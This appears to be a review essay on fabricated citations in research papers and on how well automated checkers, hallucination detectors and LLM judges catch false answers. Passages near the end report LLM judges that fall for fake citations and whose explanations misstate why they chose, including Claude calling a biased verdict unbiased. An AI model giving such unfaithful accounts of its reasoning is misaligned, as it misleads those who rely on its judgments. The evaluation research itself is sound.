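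In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models (939 of 5,514) could not be traced to any digital object. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how this figure related to the paper's breakdown of the failures. In the paper's second version, from November 2026, İlter withdraws the figure and puts the rate of fabrication at 0.14%.

The first version worked from text extracted from PDFs, and extraction often loses the spaces between words. Its rule for recognising a DOI allowed further letters, dots and slashes after the real end of the identifier. Where a space was missing, the software joined the DOI to the web address printed after it and failed to resolve the combined string. Of the 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. The first version's total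 of 939 also included 737 citations that the software had failed to parse at all.

For the second version, İlter took 9,281 references from the papers' LaTeX source files. Setting aside web pages, software and entries that could not be checked left 9,012 scholarly references. The checking software verified 8,645 of these and identified another 41 as real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 and judged 13 to be fabricated. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of fabrication was 0.08% to 0.25%.

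İlter also traced what had happened to the original 939:

- 652 were real works that the new procedure verified automatically.
- 42 were real works with a metadata error, non-scholarly sources or entries that could not be checked.
- 37 needed a manual review, which found no fabrications.
- 208 matched nothing in the reference lists and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

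So none of the citations the first version flagged was known to be fabricated. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

Two of the 13 had correct arXiv identifiers. One was the altered Self-Refine reference described earlier. The other cited CodeMixBench, a real preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but added two co-authors, changed the title and listed it as a conference paper. A checker that only tests whether an identifier leads to a paper on the right subject would pass both.

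Comparing authors helped less than expected. It flagged 67 entries whose title resembled a real one but whose authors differed, and only four of these were fabricated. It flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. For five others, searching for the altered title did not find the real work, so there were no authors to compare. The software misclassified the remaining two as real papers with a variant title.

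The second version compared authors only for entries it had not already verified by title or identifier, so a real title with invented authors could count as verified. More than half of the fabrications that Denny and colleagues found were of roughly this kind, so the 0.14% rate may be too low. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats references as independent although 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02%. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them.

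### Why most of the alarms were false

Before the manual review, the software flagged 49 references as possible fabrications. It had not found 37 of them, and the identifiers of the other 12 led to different works. The table compares these flags with İlter's final verdicts. The "other" column includes a few unresolved references.

| | Fabricated | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
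| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

Precision was 5/49 (about 10%) and recall was 5/13 (about 38%), yet the software wrongly flagged only 44 of 8,999 references (0.5%). Precision was low because there were almost 700 other references for every fabricated one, so even this low error rate produced more false alarms than there were fabrications. On a chatbot's list in which half the references were fabricated, the same error rates would give a precision of 99%.

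All eight fabrications that the software missed were partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. Flagging partial matches too would have caught all 13 known fabrications, but would have required reviewing 326 references, with a precision of 4%.

### Two audits of millions of papers

In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues published a letter in The Lancet titled *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the project began after an AI tool used to polish one of Topaz's commentaries added a non-existent reference. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor questioned it.

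The team collected 125.6 million references from papers dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that software retrieved the record for each identifier and scored how well it matched the citation. The software then removed false alarms from the mismatches and searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and as an error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong.

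This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025, and to one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. In one cancer-journal paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The team estimated the procedure's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the references it flagged may be false alarms. They did not estimate recall. They could not establish the cause, which might be language models, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts).

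Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied GPT-4o's biographies, statistically analysed 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The references came from PubMed Central and the preprint repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Their software searched for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another scholarly database, and matched 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched, and cleaner extraction of the titles reduced this to 1.54%. A final search of Google Scholar found some of the remaining titles.

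The researchers did not treat every unmatched title as fabricated. Some titles had gone unmatched before language models were in wide use, because of misprints, poor extraction or gaps in the databases. They took that earlier rate as a baseline, so in simplified form

*fabrication rate* = *unmatched rate now* − *unmatched rate before language models*

By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were fabricated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the estimated total for 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references.

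Existing safeguards caught few of these. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Correction afterwards is also rare. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...*

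### Whether the large audits repeat the mistake

İlter's main criticism is that errors in reading PDFs can look just like fabrications. This hardly applies to Topaz's audit, which used references already divided into fields and included a check of its precision. But structured data can also be wrong, as Denny and colleagues found with the publisher's records.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate is more exposed to extraction errors because they had LaTeX files for 60.9% of the arXiv papers and extracted the references in the rest from PDFs. Subtracting the baseline removes any error that stays constant, such as extraction garbling 1% of titles every year. It doesn't remove error that grew after 2022, for instance because authors began to cite more recent or informal work that the databases lacked. An increase of 0.1 percentage points from such causes would make up a quarter of the arXiv estimate.

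Extraction from PDFs is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose in the other three collections, where the researchers did not themselves extract references from PDFs. Across subfields of arXiv, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44).

The two audits still disagree widely about PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, which makes the rate roughly one in 7,700 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27%, or one in 370, about 20 times as high. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which invented works often lack. Some may come from genuine works that had become harder to match, which Zhao and colleagues would count as fabricated.

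Like İlter's, both audits check for titles that do not exist, so none of the three is designed to detect a real title with invented authors.

### Fabricated references favour prominent scholars

Zhao and colleagues also found that authors named in fabricated references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field. Authors in the fabricated references were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points.

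A likely explanation is that prominent names appear more often in training text, so a model is more likely to produce them. If so, recognising the author is a poor reason to trust a reference, because a famous name may make it slightly more likely that the reference is fabricated.

The genuine references in papers that contained fabricated ones also favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did. Models may therefore also be shifting credit towards well-known researchers when they recommend real papers, and checking whether a reference exists would not detect this.

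### How well current tools perform

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
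|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help identify problems in this set. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may have hurt its results. The test covered only three documents, so the ranking could easily change. Even for the most precise tool, only about half of the flagged references had problems, compared with nearly a third of all references in the set.

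Larger tests show how much the results depend on the references used. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built one test set by altering real references and another from errors already present in papers and preprints. The first had 2,500 false references and 3,586 genuine ones, and the second had 467 false and 2,889 genuine.

| Checker | Altered references: precision | Altered references: recall | Existing errors: precision | Existing errors: recall |
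|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 91% | 21% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 75% | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 99% | 32% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 74% | 72% | 20% | 72% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 95% | 97% | 75% | 95% |

Precision fell for every checker on the second set, partly because only 14% of its references were false, compared with 41% in the first. For GPTZero, that difference alone would have lowered precision from 74% to about 40%. Precision fell further, to 20%, because GPTZero also flagged 47% of the genuine references in the second set, compared with 17% in the first. GPT-5.2 changed even more, from no false alarms on the first set to 1,379 on the second.

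Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the genuine references, where GPTZero's results differed most between the two sets. References in real papers contain abbreviations, missing fields and outdated details, so a test that uses clean genuine entries will make a checker look better than it is.

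The definition of a false reference matters just as much. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, created false references by changing one field at a time, such as the year, venue or page numbers. Hallucinator caught only 24.5% of these, although it had caught 29 of 33 in Badalova and Mayr's test. It bases its verdict on the title and authors, so it will tend to accept a real paper with the wrong year. Li's team counts accepting such a reference as a failure, while İlter would call the entry a genuine work with a metadata error.

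CiteTracer has a third verdict for entries that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" or a page range that appears in no database. When given clean entries, GPT-5.5 wrongly labelled 174 of 271 such cases as hallucinated, while CiteTracer labelled none that way. The comparison favours CiteTracer because the same team designed the categories, the test and the system.

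Extracting references from PDFs remains a problem for these tools. In the same study, a rule-based parser read the author field of PDF references correctly 85.6% of the time, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. GPT-5.5 detected 96.7% of the false references when given clean entries and 90.0% when given a PDF.

CiteTracer also flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated, and marked the rest as uncertain. Neralla and colleagues' checker, which searches a single database, flagged 94 of the 100 fabrications that GPTZero had reported, 28 of them only as partial matches. Neither set contained genuine references, so these results measure recall but not false alarms.

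### Real works that the database lacks

Some false alarms occur because a database is incomplete. Of the 326 references İlter reviewed, 19 were real works missing from the indexes the software had searched. Another 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar sources, which such indexes often leave out.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how strongly database coverage affects results, using legal citations instead of citations to research papers. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law and cited articles of statutes. Ovcharov checked these citations against an index of the statutes cited in court decisions, then repeated the check ten weeks later, when the index had grown from about 467,000 citation records to 331 million.

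With the smaller index, 15 to 21% of each model's citations appeared to be fabricated. With the larger index, 0.1 to 1.1% of the citations in the same answers did. All 54 citations the smaller index had flagged were to real statute articles. The larger index flagged four citations. Two had article numbers beyond the end of the legal code, and one was to a real article that no court decision in the index had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which was to an article that may have been repealed.

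The apparent ranking of the models also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first with the smaller index and Amazon's Nova Pro with the larger one, although the differences between models were never statistically reliable. The smaller index had mostly measured how closely each model's citations resembled the court decisions collected by then.

### Non-existent works that the database lists

A database can also list works that don't exist. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a paper but cannot locate the work, it may create a record from the reference and label it "CITATION". Many such records represent real works, such as books that exist only in print. But in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) describes a record for an education paper that was never written, which had collected 43 citations. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before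 ChatGPT, so the original mistake may have been human. Tay notes that those papers were of poor quality and that their dates may be unreliable.

A record like this can mislead both people and software. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited the same non-existent paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

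The problem also affects the large audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This avoids rejecting real but obscure works, but a fabricated reference can also pass once enough authors have copied it. They found that records with citations but no traceable publication had become much more common since 2024.

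OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear safer in this respect because they seem to show only references they can match to a work already in their databases. But if the matching is too loose, they may link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and anyone who follows the link from the fabricated reference will reach a genuine publication.

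## Automated detectors that read only the text

Databases can confirm that a reference exists, but most claims in a model's answer have no record to check against. Companies that build services on commercial models usually can't read the models' internal states, and sampling every answer several times is expensive. Detectors that need only the question and the answer are therefore appealing, and in some tests they reach an AUROC above 0.9. Much of that success comes from how researchers produced the false answers for those tests.

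### What the software computes

The simplest measure is word overlap. Software turns each text into a list of word counts and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists,

*similarity* = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* multiplies the counts word by word and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the square root of *a* · *a*. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their four words, so they score 3/4. A common refinement called TF-IDF gives rare words more weight. If the names of the cities counted double, the similarity would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43.

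Sentence embeddings extend this idea from words to meaning. A sentence encoder is a small neural network trained to convert each text into a few hundred numbers, with related texts getting similar numbers. "Doctor" and "physician" then count as close although they are different words.

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI) and train the classifier on sentence pairs labelled by people.

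A language model can also act as a judge, prompted to decide whether an answer to a question is right or which of two answers is better. The judge may have learned the right answer in training.

Overlap, embedding and entailment scores all depend on what the software compares the answer with. A mismatch with a source document or a correct answer can indicate an error. If the software has only the question, the score mostly reflects whether the answer is on topic, and "Sydney" is as relevant as "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital.

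### False answers written to order

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, a popular test set for detectors. They took 30,000 items from existing datasets, divided equally between questions, dialogues and summaries, and had ChatGPT write a false version of each. For questions, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and some background, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". They suggested four kinds of mistake, such as contradicting the background or misreading the question. ChatGPT wrote two false answers for each question. The researchers then asked it which was correct, although neither was, and kept the one it chose.

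In one pair, the right answer to a question about a politician's party is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". The set also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled, 977 of which contained hallucinations.

To test models on HaluEval, Li and colleagues gave them one answer or summary at a time, randomly chosen to be true or false, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT classified 62.6% of the answers and 58.5% of the summaries correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The best result on answers was 69.8%, from Claude 2. These models are obsolete, but they evidently had difficulty recognising the false answers. Much simpler software separates HaluEval's true and false answers almost perfectly.

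### A control based on word overlap

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the other 11 models with four methods on two datasets. Most of the methods use internal states or word probabilities, so they are not text-only detectors. To find out how much of the methods' success could come from wording, the researchers added a control that measures the TF-IDF similarity between the false answer and the reference answer.

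The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, learns from how internal states change between layers. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, reads a single layer, and SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with ten more samples.

| Dataset | Word-overlap control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
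| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal (court cases) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth (answers from supplied documents) | none | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

For the first four datasets, the researchers fed the model each dataset's own true and false answers instead of having it write its own, so its internal states partly reflected how those answers were worded. When they let Llama answer HaluEval's questions freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is the paper's most persuasive result because the method and the questions stayed the same. But a model's natural errors may also be harder to detect than invented ones, so wording may not account for the whole drop.

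The control exposes a weakness in the test, but it is not useful as a detector because it requires the reference answer, and anyone who had that could check the model's answer directly. The published formula is also incomplete because it gives one similarity for each pair of answers, while an AUROC needs a score for each answer. It is therefore unclear how the 0.98 was calculated.

How later researchers use HaluEval is part of the problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as putting the correct and false answers in the same prompt, but in the original test the judge read only one of them.

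### Numbers that do not agree

Several results in *PARALLAX* differ from one part of the paper to another.

| Result | Main table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Word-overlap control on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 |
| Five established methods on HaluBench | 0.31 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |

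Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method beats chance on the RAGTruth dataset, but this is wrong if the score of 0.78 in their main table is correct. That score is for a method that measures how much the model's internal states vary across ten sampled answers.

The probes DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, but their success may partly reflect wording clues. The paper treats the dataset as free of such clues, which is consistent with a word-overlap control score of 0.50, or chance, but not with 0.77. If the control scored 0.77, the probes still do better than word overlap, but overlap alone gets more than halfway from chance to a perfect score.

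The discrepancy among the three figures for DRIFT on HaluEval affects the headline result. Two of them imply a large drop when the model answers freely. The third, 0.64, comes from a table on how well probes transfer between datasets and implies almost no drop. The paper also has a rule that flags any method within 0.05 of the control as suspect. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval meets that condition, but the main table lists it as the best unflagged result.

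*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) adds to the case against HaluEval. Marín's detector used only the similarity between each question and its answer, without the reference, and reached an AUROC of 0.941 on 10,000 HaluEval items. Marín also describes HaluBench's false answers as written by a model on instruction, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as freely generated. If Marín is right, the control's 0.77 on HaluBench is easier to understand.

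### Three types of error

Marín tries to predict which errors embeddings can reveal. Encoders learn from texts that belong together, so they place texts with similar topics, vocabulary and form close together, whether or not the texts are true. Suitable answers to a question therefore occupy one region of the embedding space, which Marín calls the plausibility region. The paper distinguishes three types of hallucination.

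1. Unfaithfulness. The model has a document to work from but ignores it, and its answer stays closer to the question than to the document.
2. Confabulation. The answer brings in content from outside the plausibility region, such as an invented institution or mechanism.
3. Within-frame error. The answer is false but shares the vocabulary, named entities and sentence form of the correct one, like "Sydney" for "Canberra".

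To detect unfaithfulness, Marín divides the angle between the embeddings of the answer and question by the angle between those of the answer and document. A ratio below 1 suggests that the model ignored the document. On HaluEval, the ratio averaged 1.18 for genuine answers and 0.91 for false ones. Its AUROC of 0.805 was lower than that of plain similarity, but unlike similarity, the ratio indicates what went wrong. The method requires a source document, so it isn't text-only.

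To detect confabulation, the software averages the directions from questions to verified answers, then scores a new answer by the cosine similarity between its direction and that average. On claims that experts had checked in their own fields, this method's AUROC was 0.243 higher than an entailment classifier's, but the classifier scored 0.452, which is below chance. On GPT-3's biographies, the method's AUROC was 0.131 lower than the classifier's. Marín attributes this to the biographies' mix of confabulations and within-frame errors. That explanation fits the theory, but Marín proposed it after the result was known.

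### Answers that a person made up

HaluEval's false answers came from a model instructed to write them, so detectors may do worse on the errors models make when answering real questions. For a closer comparison, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, making something up where necessary. The questions covered nine areas, including programming, medicine, finance and law. Each false answer was within 20% of the length of a verified one, so detectors could not rely on length to tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible false answers to the same questions.

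The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one was. Guessing would give 50%.

| Sentence encoder | HaluEval | Person | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 95.4% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.2% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 96.6% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| gte-small | 88.4% | 69.3% | 73.6% |

Detection worked much less well on the invented answers than on HaluEval. The entailment classifier did even worse, at 57.5% on the person's answers. All these rates come from comparing a false answer with the correct one, which a detector in real use does not have. When the entailment classifier scored answers separately, its AUROC was 0.536.

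Marín suggests that HaluEval is easy because instructing a model to write false content leaves traces in the text. But Claude was given the same kind of instruction, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, so the cause is more likely to be something specific to HaluEval. It may be length, since the HaluEval prompt let the false answer run about five words longer than the right one, which can be a single word. HaluEval's true and false answers are also strangely dissimilar in this study. With two of the encoders, their average similarity was only about 0.1, compared with more than 0.7 for the person's answers. That is hard to reconcile with a test set that includes pairs like "Conservative" and "Labour Party", and Marín does not explain it.

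Detection also varied by subject. The detection rate was 56.9% in what Marín calls template domains, where answers follow a fixed pattern and an error changes only what fills the slots. For example, a false answer about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows sharing a value, might say the command splits a query between machines, but the answer would still have the usual structure of a technical explanation. The rate was 87.8% in declarative domains, which deal with how the world works. A false answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 might say it corrects protein folding, using words that a correct answer wouldn't contain.

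The percentages match 37 of the 65 programming questions (56.9%) and 129 of the other 147 (87.8%). Together these make 166 of 212, the 78.3% in the table for all-mpnet-base-v2. So the "declarative" group apparently includes finance and law, although Marín expects errors about rules to be hard to detect because they keep the field's vocabulary. Only 18 errors in that group went undetected, so even if all 18 were in finance and law, the detection rate there would be 65% (33 of 51), higher than for programming. The experiment is good evidence that false answers about code are harder to detect this way, but weaker evidence for Marín's explanation.

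One English-speaking person wrote all the human answers, and someone else might invent things differently. Four of the nine subjects also have fewer than 15 questions, too few to say much about them separately.

### When detectors prefer the false answer

TruthfulQA pairs each of its 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. Marín uses it to test the prediction that within-frame errors cannot be detected from the angles between embeddings.

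| Method | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.311 |
| Similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
| Direction from question to answer | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

Entailment and similarity both tended to score the misconceptions higher than the true answers, with AUROCs well below 0.5. The true answers are longer and more hedged, so they look less like straightforward replies. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.69 for entailment and 0.64 for similarity, but the reversed similarity score would fail on HaluEval, where the original reached 0.941. Users would need to know what kind of errors to expect before deciding whether to reverse the similarity score.

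The direction measure was no better than chance, as predicted, but a classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 0.731, so the embeddings contain something that separates the answers. Marín attributes this to writing style, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, for instance by matching the answers for length and hedging. The style differences also make TruthfulQA an imperfect test of within-frame errors, which by definition have the same form as the correct answer. Pairs that differ in a single name or number would test the prediction more directly. There is also no general proof of the prediction.

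### Training on labelled errors

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested whether training a detector on examples of real errors solves these problems, using 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The detectors also received a source text to compare with, so their task was easier than a text-only detector's. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

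A model trained on RAGTruth scored 0.865 on that dataset's question-answering portion, but 0.435 and 0.327 on two other sets of questions. Another detector, FAVA, scored 0.235 on the test set from its own project. These low scores are partly due to trained detectors being tuned to the error rate in their training data. One detector was trained on a set in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, and it flagged far too much when errors were rare.

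GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the task, was the most consistent detector. It scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six types of text when it reasoned before answering. Its average was 0.498, compared with 0.425 without reasoning.

### What sways a model judge

A general-purpose model can use its own knowledge to judge an answer, but it may also respond to how the answer looks. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked seven language models to judge pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, and told them to ignore length. They then altered one of the answers. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judges chose the altered answer. The 2026 judges are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

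| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding added to the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone in the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

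GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding or invented citations. The 2026 judges disfavoured both, and an emotional tone in the better answer usually made them reject it. The same tone in the worse answer had little effect because they already rarely chose that answer.

A judge may be right to distrust the answers with citations, because the citations were invented and some were absurd. One attached a 1994 quotation from Nelson Mandela to an answer about a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the distrust is justified. The emotional versions may also have been less clear. One angry answer to a simple price calculation began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

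The judges' verdicts did depend on content. When the researchers replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense about unicorn horns and dragon scales but kept the correct result, the 2026 judges changed their verdict in 89 to 97% of cases. That was an easy test, and it involved bad reasoning rather than a false conclusion. In the padding and tone tests, both answers were correct and one was clearer, so those results measure the judges' preferences rather than their ability to detect fabrication.

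Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. An emotional tone in the better answer misled these models too, cutting a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Judges also respond to labels unrelated to the answer's content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert, but rarely mentioned the label when they explained their verdict. Their explanations are therefore a poor way to check for such biases.

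### False answers with fake citations

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested judges on answers that differed in truth as well as style. They had a model rewrite pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. In one version, the false answers cited invented studies and institutions while the true answers stayed plain. In another, the false answers sounded certain and the true ones sounded hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer. The last column gives the results when the prompt included a warning about appeals to authority.

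| Judge | Confident tone | Fake citations | Fake citations, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

A confident tone rarely misled the judges, but fake citations misled them much more often and reduced Gemma's accuracy to chance. The study has no results for the original pairs, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. Difficult questions are probably not the main cause of the errors, because the judges made far fewer errors on the same questions when the false answers only sounded confident.

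The improvement after a warning is hard to interpret because only the false answers had citations. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% without assessing whether any answer was true. To find out whether the warning made the judges better at telling true answers from false ones, the researchers would also have to add citations to true answers, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

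Yin and colleagues also prompted each judge to review its own verdict for bias. This corrected 28 of Claude's 106 errors, whereas the warning corrected 62. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still described its verdict as unbiased.

These judges often chose answers with fake citations, whereas the 2026 judges in the other study tended to avoid them. The two studies used different models and added citations differently. Lukassen and colleagues attached a single citation to the end of an unchanged answer, while Yin and colleagues worked scholarly language and references into the false answer itself. Fabrications in a model's ordinary prose are closer to those used by Yin and colleagues.

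### Judging one answer at a time

Users usually have to decide whether a single answer is true, which is harder than choosing between two answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task with four small open models, which rated their own answers without looking anything up. On question answering, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.68. The range rose to 0.68 to 0.77 when each model was asked whether its answer was true or false and the probability it gave to "false" was used as the score, but this method requires access to the model's probabilities. The SAPLMA probe reached 0.74 to 0.81.

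The ratings were less reliable on other tasks. For answers based on supplied documents, the true-or-false question gave an AUROC of 0.73 with one model and 0.54 with another. Larger models contain more knowledge and may judge better, but the tests of leading models described here either let them compare two answers or gave them a source.

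## Readers' prior beliefs and errors that match them

Text-only detectors have to judge an answer by its wording or by what a model learned in training. People can also compare it with what they already believe. Many of the students Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed seem to have done this, since they described hallucinations as illogical or unexpected. This comparison does not help readers notice a false answer that fits their beliefs.

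### When agreement is good evidence

Checking an answer against one's beliefs is often sensible. Suppose a reader and a chatbot each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, the answer is right 94% of the time (64 out of 68).

A chatbot's agreement with a reader is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time but both are wrong on 10% of questions, an answer they agree on is right 87.5% of the time. If all their mistakes coincide, this falls to 80%, and the chatbot's agreement adds nothing. Shared mistakes are likely when the reader has heard a popular myth that also appears in the model's training text, or when the chatbot repeats a view the reader expressed in the question.

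A false answer can fit a reader's beliefs in two ways. The reader may hold the same false belief, for instance that Napoleon was unusually short, and need new information to reject it. Or the reader may know the truth but miss a wrong detail because everything around it fits.

### Readiness to accept and ability to tell true from false

People might accept more false answers of the kind they expect because they apply a lower standard to expected answers, or because they are worse at telling which expected answers are true. Signal detection theory separates these effects. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of truth, and that the strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for true answers and one for false, with true answers stronger on average. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a threshold.

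Let *H* be the share of true answers that the reader accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*d′* (pronounced "d prime") measures how well a reader can tell true answers from false ones. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a reader who cannot tell them apart. The threshold, *c*, is negative for a reader inclined to accept answers and positive for one inclined to reject them. The table gives an invented example.

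| Answers | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Unexpected | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

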